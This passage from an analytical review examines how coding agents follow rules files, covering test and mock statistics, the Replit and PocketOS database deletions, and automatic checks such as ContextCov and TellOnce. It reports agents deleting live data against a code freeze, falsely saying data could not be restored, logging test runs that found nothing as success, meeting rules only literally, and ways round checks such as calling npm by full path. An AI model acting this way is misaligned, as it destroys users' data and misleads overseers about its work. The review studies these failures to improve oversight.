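The scripts also received whole files, with no record of which lines the agent had changed. An agent that edits one line of a file can therefore be blamed for an old violation elsewhere in it. Old code that follows a rule can also hide a new violation.

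The overall average is close to the 57% to 66% that agents reached in SWE-CC, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the rules differ and the checkers are imprecise.

### How often agents' pull requests include tests

Other researchers have counted tests in agents' pull requests without looking at the rules. A pull request is a better unit than a commit for counting tests because it can contain both a fix and its test, even if the agent committed them separately.

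In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

Much of that increase comes from a change in which agents were active. In January, Devin wrote every pull request in the sample, and the share among its pull requests hardly changed (31% in January, 34% in July). By July, Codex wrote about 70% of the pull requests, and the share among them had risen from 31% in May to 58%. The table of monthly figures implies a much smaller rise for the other four agents together, from about 33% in May to 38% in July.

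The share with tests also varied by type of task. For bug fixes, like the invoice repair, it ranged from 27% for Cursor to 46% for Copilot, and for new features from 30% for Cursor to 58% for Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, most models created a test file for well over half of the bugs they worked on. The different models and projects may explain some of this gap, but agents may also write many temporary test files that never become part of a pull request.

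Haque and colleagues could not reliably tell whether an agent or a person made later changes to the tests in a pull request, so it isn't always clear who deserves credit for them. Among pull requests that touched tests only in the initial submission, someone later revised those test files in 4% of cases for Codex and 59% for Devin.

### Comparisons with human work

These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how often people include tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't, all from the same 391 Java projects.

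Overall, 60.1% of pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those without. But developers used agents more in projects where pull requests included tests less often. When the researchers compared pull requests of the same size within the same project, they estimated that in a typical project 55.0% of those with an agent change test code, compared with 45.8% of those without. The difference varied widely between projects, and in 114 of the 391 projects, pull requests with an agent changed tests less often.

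Within the same project, pull requests with an agent were more likely than those without one to add tests, and less likely to modify or delete existing tests. Milanese and colleagues suggest that developers may instruct agents to add tests and not to revise old ones, but they didn't examine any instructions. Adding a test may also be easier than changing one, because the agent doesn't have to work out what the existing test was for.

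None of these counts measures whether an agent tested every changed function. The closest figure covers pull requests that changed both tests and other code. In a typical project, 57.5% of those involving an agent changed at least one test that called a changed function, compared with 55.1% of those without one. A pull request needed only one such test to count, however many functions it changed. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the analysis misses some calls.

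The researchers also ran the test suites for 3,619 pull requests from 95 projects that they could build. When a pull request changed both tests and other code, the tests ran only about half of the new lines, 51.3% with an agent and 48.1% without. That difference could be due to chance. So a pull request can count as including tests even when much of its new code never runs in any test.

The tests that agents added were similar to human ones. Only 6.4% of them had no check that could fail on a wrong result, compared with 10.6% of human tests. In benchmark runs, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found far more print statements than assertions. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark files were working notes, while the tests here had passed review and become part of a project.

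Edits can also remove a test's checks. This happened in 0.79% of the tests modified in pull requests with an agent and 0.49% of those modified in other pull requests. The cases were too few, and too concentrated in a few projects, to show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. Some of the edits may only have moved the checks into a shared function.

### Mocks that break one rule and follow another

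*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* analysed about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects, all with configuration files for coding agents. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, against 13% for other commits. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' and 26% of the others added mocks. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures as shares of all commits, but the calculation uses only commits that changed tests.)

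Differences between projects also explain part of this gap. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share was 36% for agent commits and 28% for other commits. In 282 projects with less agent activity, it was 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers call negligible. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in Java, though their estimate was imprecise and they didn't count mocks shared by a whole group of tests.

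A count of mocks does not measure compliance, as two of the projects show. The rules file of browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, contains the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception only for the language model. The researchers found five agent commits there that added mocks. Three fell under that exception, and the other two seemed to break the rule. In Home Assistant, a home automation system, the Copilot rules file includes the instruction "Mock external APIs". Agents added mocks in 61 of the 87 commits in which they changed its tests, and many of those mocks may be what the team asked for.

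Even the browser-use example doesn't give a compliance rate. To calculate one, the researchers would also have to count the times an agent could have used a forbidden mock but didn't.

### Why commits can't show that a rule had an effect

If a project's rules file says to add tests and 60% of its agents' pull requests include them, the rule may have raised that figure from 20% or had no effect. Given the same prompt on SWE-bench Verified, some models almost never created test files and others almost always did, so a model's default behavior alone can produce almost any rate.

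A developer may have asked the agent directly for a test or told it not to write one, but the repository usually doesn't include that request. People may also add tests before a pull request is merged, or reject a pull request that lacks them. Milanese and colleagues included only merged pull requests, so their figures describe what projects accepted after review, which may differ from what agents first produced. Their comparison group may also contain work by agents that left no trace.

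A team that writes a rule about tests probably cares more about tests in other ways too, so comparing projects with and without the rule wouldn't isolate its effect. It would be better to follow each project before and after it added the rule, alongside similar projects that never did. Voria and colleagues have the dated file versions needed to start this. But nearly half of the developers surveyed by Cai and colleagues said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. If a team adds a rule after an unusually bad week, the agent will probably do better the next week even without the rule.

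### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming platform, when the agent deleted the application's live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

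Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records repeated instructions not to make any, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) describes an instruction not to change code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On any reasonable reading, these instructions forbade deleting the database without asking.

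Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one that real users depend on. So the agent could reach that database while it was still building the application. Fortune describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to live systems, but it evidently didn't block the agent's commands, so in practice it was just another instruction to the model.

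The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but it did, and Lemkin got the data back. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised an investigation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Replit also began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. An agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the development copy, but it should now be unable to reach the live data.

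### What an agent's explanation of itself is worth

Much of the coverage centred on the agent's account. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score its behaviour, rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it."

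These statements are weak evidence about why the agent deleted the database. When Lemkin asked for a reason, the model generated a new answer from the conversation, which by then included the deletion and his complaints about it. An apology that mentions panic is a likely continuation of such a conversation, regardless of why the agent ran the command that deleted the data.

Several other causes could have led to the same apology. The harness might have dropped the instruction when it compacted the conversation, and the model might have seen it again only when Lemkin repeated it. The agent might have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It might also have had the instruction in context all along but given more weight to its task. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the statement "I ignored all of it" doesn't help identify which one occurred.

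Investigators can check some parts of an agent's account. They can use a log to see which command it ran and whether it asked first, and the model's full input at that moment would show whether the instruction was still there. The agent's earlier reasoning, if the harness saved it, is better evidence than a reason given afterwards, though it may be incomplete too. Rerunning the model many times from the same point, with and without the freeze instruction, would show whether the instruction had any influence.

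The agent's claim that the data could not be restored was the only one Lemkin could easily test, and it turned out to be false. That is a good reason not to rely on the agent's claims about its own motives, which nobody could test.

### A rule about git at PocketOS

It isn't clear that the agent in the April 2026 PocketOS incident broke the system rule quoted in the published account. The agent deleted a database volume, the storage that holds a database's files. The rule named git commands, which manage a project's recorded history, but didn't mention database volumes.

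Read literally, then, the rule didn't cover the deletion. A person would probably see that a ban on destructive git commands is meant to prevent irreversible damage, and would take the same care with a database. It is reasonable to want that from an agent too. But failing to extend a rule to a new situation is a different mistake from disregarding an explicit ban, and better wording might have prevented that failure.

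The claim that the agent knowingly violated its rules rests largely on the explanation it gave afterwards. An agent asked why it broke a rule is likely to agree that it did, even if the rule doesn't apply. In this case the rule was quoted, and the agent's explanation doesn't match it well.

Whether the cause was a gap in the rule, a misunderstanding or disobedience, the deletion was also possible only because the agent had access to credentials that allowed it.

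### Why incidents give no failure rate

The Replit case is well documented, and it is enough on its own to show that Replit's agent, at least in the version Lemkin used, could take a destructive action despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also shows that development work was linked to live data, a weakness Replit could fix without knowing how often its agents ignore a freeze.

We can't tell from either case how likely such a failure is. A hundred reported deletions would be a failure rate of 1% if agents had been told not to touch a database in 10,000 sessions, but 0.001% if they had been told this in 10 million. No one publishes the number of sessions in which an agent respected a freeze, because nothing happened in them to report.

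Reporting is also selective among failures, covering a deleted company database but rarely a missing test or a wrongly formatted commit message. Reported incidents can increase even as each agent becomes more reliable, because more people use agents or journalists pay more attention.

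## Written rules compared with automatic checks

A credential without permission to delete the PocketOS database would have saved it whatever the model did, while better wording in the prompt only might have. Teams can similarly back up an ordinary written rule with a program that tests the result and rejects work that fails. The outcome then depends less on how likely the model is to follow the rule and more on how well the program tests for what the team meant.

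Checking only some of the rules helps. For the agent that follows each of twenty rules 95% of the time, reliable checks on ten of them would raise the strict pass rate from about 36% to about 60%.

### Where a check can run

Most tools for automatic checks are older than coding agents. A linter checks only the files, so it can't detect whether the agent ran the tests.

A hook runs inside the agent's session. Anthropic lists hooks for Claude Code that run before a tool call, after a tool call and when the agent finishes responding. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it. For tests, nader's *Agent Hooks* suggests one hook that runs the test suite after edits and another that can keep the agent from finishing.

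A Claude Code hook can silently fail to block the violations it detects. Crosley explains in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook blocks an action if its program ends with exit code 2, but not if it ends with exit code 1, the usual signal for failure. Breaking the rule once on purpose is a quick way to check whether the hook blocks it.

Continuous integration checks code from both people and agents, but an agent may have ended its session by the time a check fails. Permission limits act earlier, by making an action impossible. According to OpenAI, the Codex harness enforces the sandbox (the area an agent may work in) and the approval policies a developer has configured. Such limits can enforce a ban on touching a live database, but they can't make an agent write a test.

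### How ContextCov turns a rules file into checks

Writing a check for every rule by hand is slow. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that has language models write the checks from the rules file:

1. **Read the file.** Software splits the rules file into items and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" is a rule about backend tests, not about the whole project.
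2. **Restate each rule.** A model rewrites the item as a sentence that makes sense without its headings.
3. **Choose a type of check.** The model sorts the rule into one of four groups: commands, code patterns, project structure, or design principles that need judgement.
4. **Generate the check.** For the first three groups, Claude Code writes a short Python program, tries it on the project and revises it. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model that will act as reviewer. Developers can read and edit the results.
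5. **Run it while the agent works.** To check commands, ContextCov puts a substitute program in front of tools such as `npm`, so it can inspect each call first. Other programs parse the code or map which files import which. The model reviewer can only issue warnings.
6. **Return the failure.** The rules file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`. If an agent tries that command, ContextCov blocks it, quotes the rule and tells the agent to look at the output of the running build instead.

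The system enforces ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers everywhere, even if the team meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma accepts the false alarms because they push teams to write more precise rules. The system also isn't a security barrier, since an agent could presumably get around the substitute program by calling `npm` by its full path.

### What the 88.3% measures

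Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using the OpenCode agent with GPT-5.2. The agent had a rules file in its context in all three conditions. In two of them, it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from Claude Opus 4.5 as a reviewer or from ContextCov's checks.

| | Rules file only | With model reviewer | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
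| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The first row, which Sharma calls compliance, is a strict pass rate. The gain from 67.0% to 88.3% is partly built into the design, because the agent revised its patches using feedback from the same checks that graded the final versions. The 88.3% therefore measures how often an agent can satisfy these particular checks.

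The automatic checks make mistakes. People inspected 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. The sample contained only flagged code, so it can't show how many violations the checks missed.

The checks made little difference on a second measure. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the final patches against the rules file and had no complaints about 30.1% of those made with checks and 29.2% of those made without. Sharma thinks this is because the reviewer complains about things the checks don't test. That is plausible, but it also means that the checks did nothing to fix the problems the reviewer found.

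The result is also limited because the projects had no rules files of their own. A language model wrote them from contribution guides, linter settings and similar sources, which probably made the rules easier to check than most. The 50.3% for the model reviewer is also uncertain, because the paper gives identical figures (151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 problems) for the programs' verdicts and the reviewer's.

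With checks, the agent resolved 22 issues that it had failed with the rules file alone, but failed 9 that it had resolved without checks. The difference is significant if considered alone (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the agent with checks also had more rounds to work in. I conclude only that the checks did not make the repairs worse.

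The paper claims a 3.4-fold saving for the checks relative to the model reviewer. Tasks took 29% longer with the checks than with the rules file alone, not counting the one-time work of generating 788 checks.

### From a correction to a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a developer's corrections instead of a rules file. When a developer complains, for example, that the agent has left debug files behind again, a model decides whether the complaint should apply beyond the current task, writes a rule with its scope and exceptions, and compares it with the rules already stored. In a test with 192 instructions, TellOnce kept 113 of the 120 that were meant to last and none of the 72 that were temporary or unclear about when they applied.

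Each stored rule then has one of four outcomes:

- **Program check.** The rule applies everywhere without exceptions, and it requires certain fields in a structured reply, a word limit or an exact value.
- **Model-based check.** The rule needs interpretation. An example is a rule to preserve comments that explain why a workaround exists, where rewording is fine but losing the reason is not.
- **Guidance only.** The rule is clear, but TellOnce couldn't produce a check that works. The agent still receives the text.
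- **No use.** The meaning is unclear, so the agent doesn't receive the rule at all.

Before TellOnce uses a check, a model writes three to nine example cases with expected answers, and a separate call to the same model labels the cases without seeing those answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gets every case right. The rule "Add a test for every changed function" fits none of the three kinds of program check, so at best it would get a model-based check.

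Zhou and colleagues first tested the idea on 19 coding tasks based on one developer's past sessions, with 29 requirements and six models. Agents met 31.6% of the requirements without rules, 55.0% with the rules as text and 70.1% with automatic checks. The agents with checks also received more explicit rules, which stated when they applied and what counted as following them, so the checks may not account for the whole improvement over text rules.

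A later experiment better separates the effects of written rules and checks, because it gave agents the same learned rules either as text or with checks. On ClawArena, a benchmark of tasks in a changing workspace, checks cut the share of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences by 15 to 16 percentage points for all three models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share fell from 49.8% to 34.7%. On travel planning, where agents already broke far fewer preferences, it fell by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. Neither benchmark is mainly about coding.

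The grading was more independent than Sharma's because the grader didn't see the results of TellOnce's checks. But GPT-6 Luna did both the checking and the grading, so the same errors could appear in both.

On 49 real coding tasks, agents with TellOnce scored higher than agents with no memory of earlier tasks. Their first versions scored 1.8 points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.6 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol. After further conversation with a simulated user, the differences were 0.6 and 5.4 points, respectively. These scores measure the quality of the work, not whether the agents followed rules, and the remembered text could have produced the gains without any automatic checks.

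### Four checks for the test rule

Neither system settles what a check for "Add a test for every changed function" should look like. In the invoice repair, the old code returns €200 for a €200 invoice with a 10% discount, and the new code should return €180. A team could write any of these checks:

| Check | What it catches | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A test file changed | A repair with no test | An empty test, or a test of something else |
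| The test suite ran and passed | A repair that breaks existing tests, or a false report that they passed | A script that prints "180" and asserts nothing |
| The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | A test of an invoice with no discount | A test that expects the wrong total, if the new code returns it |
| The new test fails when a program damages the function | A test that never calls the function or ignores its result | Depends on the damage |

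The first check needs only a list of changed files. A pull request can easily pass it by accident because, as Milanese and colleagues note, the tests and code it changes may be unrelated. The check also raises a false alarm when an agent only corrects a code comment.

For the second check, the program should run the test suite itself and confirm that the run found tests. Looking for a test command in the trajectory is not enough. In the experiment with outdated rules files, agents ran a command that found no tests, and Claude Code recorded it as a success.

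The third check enforces the strict reading of the rule. A program runs the new tests on the old version of the project, then on the new version. At least one test must fail on the old code, and all must pass on the new code. Any test that calls a new function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks very little. The program should therefore count only failed assertions, and new functions need a different check. Tidying also needs an exemption, but if the agent decides what counts as tidying, it can exempt itself.

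A test that genuinely fails on the old code can still be wrong. Suppose the agent subtracts €10 from a €200 total instead of 10%, and writes a test that expects €190. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the check accepts both the wrong repair and the wrong test. Someone has to compare the expected total with what the customer should pay.

The fourth check is a form of mutation testing, in which a program deliberately breaks code to see whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version to grade agents on 90 test-writing tasks. The tests have to pass on the working code and fail when it is replaced with a stub that does nothing useful. In a task from the document manager paperless-ngx, the stub always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested a case where 0 was the right answer, so its test passed on the broken code too. Raghavendra and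 colleagues repeatedly saw weak assertions like this.

A stub is too crude to catch some weak tests, though. If the invoice function returned nothing, even the test with no discount would fail, so the check would accept that test. Changing the minus sign before the discount to a plus would expose the weakness, because an invoice with no discount comes to €200 either way and the test would still pass. Small changes like this catch more weak tests, but each one requires another test run. To cover every changed function, the program also has to list them and repeat the process for each.

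Agents can do well under this kind of scrutiny. In one set of projects in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), test suites by three agents caught 84% to 86% of the planted faults on average, compared with 67% for the human-written suites. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reports only 12 tests with critical flaws across three projects. It lists possible flaws that a lenient check would miss, such as tests that can't fail, tests that suppress the error they should report, and tests that log a result instead of asserting it.

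### Which rules a program can check

Whether a program can check a rule depends mostly on what evidence the agent leaves by following it. A program can check rules about names, formatting and imports by reading the finished files. It has to watch the session to check whether the agent ran a command, and it needs both the old and new versions to check whether something was preserved. No program can establish that a person has read and understood a change, which some projects' rules on AI contributions require.

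Rules about quality can be checked automatically only after someone rewrites them as something measurable. A team can turn "keep functions small" into a limit of 40 lines, but an agent can meet that limit by splitting one clear function into two confusing ones.

Even concrete rules are often hard to turn into automatic checks. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences about which parts of a project may import which, but could turn only 176 of them into checks. Their program first reported that the code already broke 51 of these rules when the team wrote them. On review, 18 of those reports were wrong, mostly because the check didn't match the rule's meaning or missed a stated exception. In their study of real commits, Voria and colleagues got a working script for 63% of the instructions that should have been observable in the files. A check also has to establish when its rule applies, so Dang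 and colleagues gave each SWE-CC checker a precondition.

ContextCov's checks also flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of 12 projects, before any agent had worked on it. A team that ran the checks on whole projects would get failures unrelated to the agent's work, so it makes more sense to check only the changes, which ContextCov allows.

### What prose can still do

For rules that need judgement, a team can have another model check compliance. Anthropic offers hooks in which a Claude model evaluates a condition. These hooks guarantee that a review takes place, but not that its verdict is correct, and the model reviewer in Sharma's experiment did not help.

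*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an approach between written rules and automatic checks. A program inserts the relevant rules into the agent's plan and blocks the agent from completing a step until it has submitted evidence for each strict rule. The program does not assess the quality of that evidence. Two engineers graded 36 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two web applications. Agents followed 51% of the rules normally, 68% with the rules in the plan and 80% when they also had to submit evidence. Compliance rose most for process rules, such as asking before a destructive action, from 35% to 87%. The full system used about four times as many tokens, and each task ran only once per condition.

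In some of the remaining failures, the agent followed a rule literally but didn't achieve its purpose. One rule required the screen to show changes without the user having to refresh the page. The agent made the page refresh itself, so the user lost their place, which the rule was meant to prevent. An automatic check that only tested whether the screen had updated would have accepted this result.

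A sentence of explanation might prevent that kind of mistake, but there is little evidence on whether giving reasons helps. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference for Claude Opus 5, while Claude Sonnet 5 was much more sensitive to how the rule was written. The rule only asked for a comment in each function, so there was little for a reason to clarify.

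The explanation can also go into the failure message. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends linter messages that include instructions for correcting the problem. Instead of "test check failed", the team's hook could report that the new test also passes on the old code, with an instruction to write one that would fail if the missing-discount bug returned.

The same article argues for using both methods, because an agent with only checks keeps making the same mistakes, and a team with only written rules never learns whether the rules worked. None of these experiments tested checks without written rules, so they don't show that a team can delete a rule from its file once a linter enforces it. Some rules will stay in prose anyway. A program can count the mocks in a test, but deciding whether a particular mock is justified takes some understanding of the project. *Are Coding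 Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* recommends putting guidance about mocks in the rules file.
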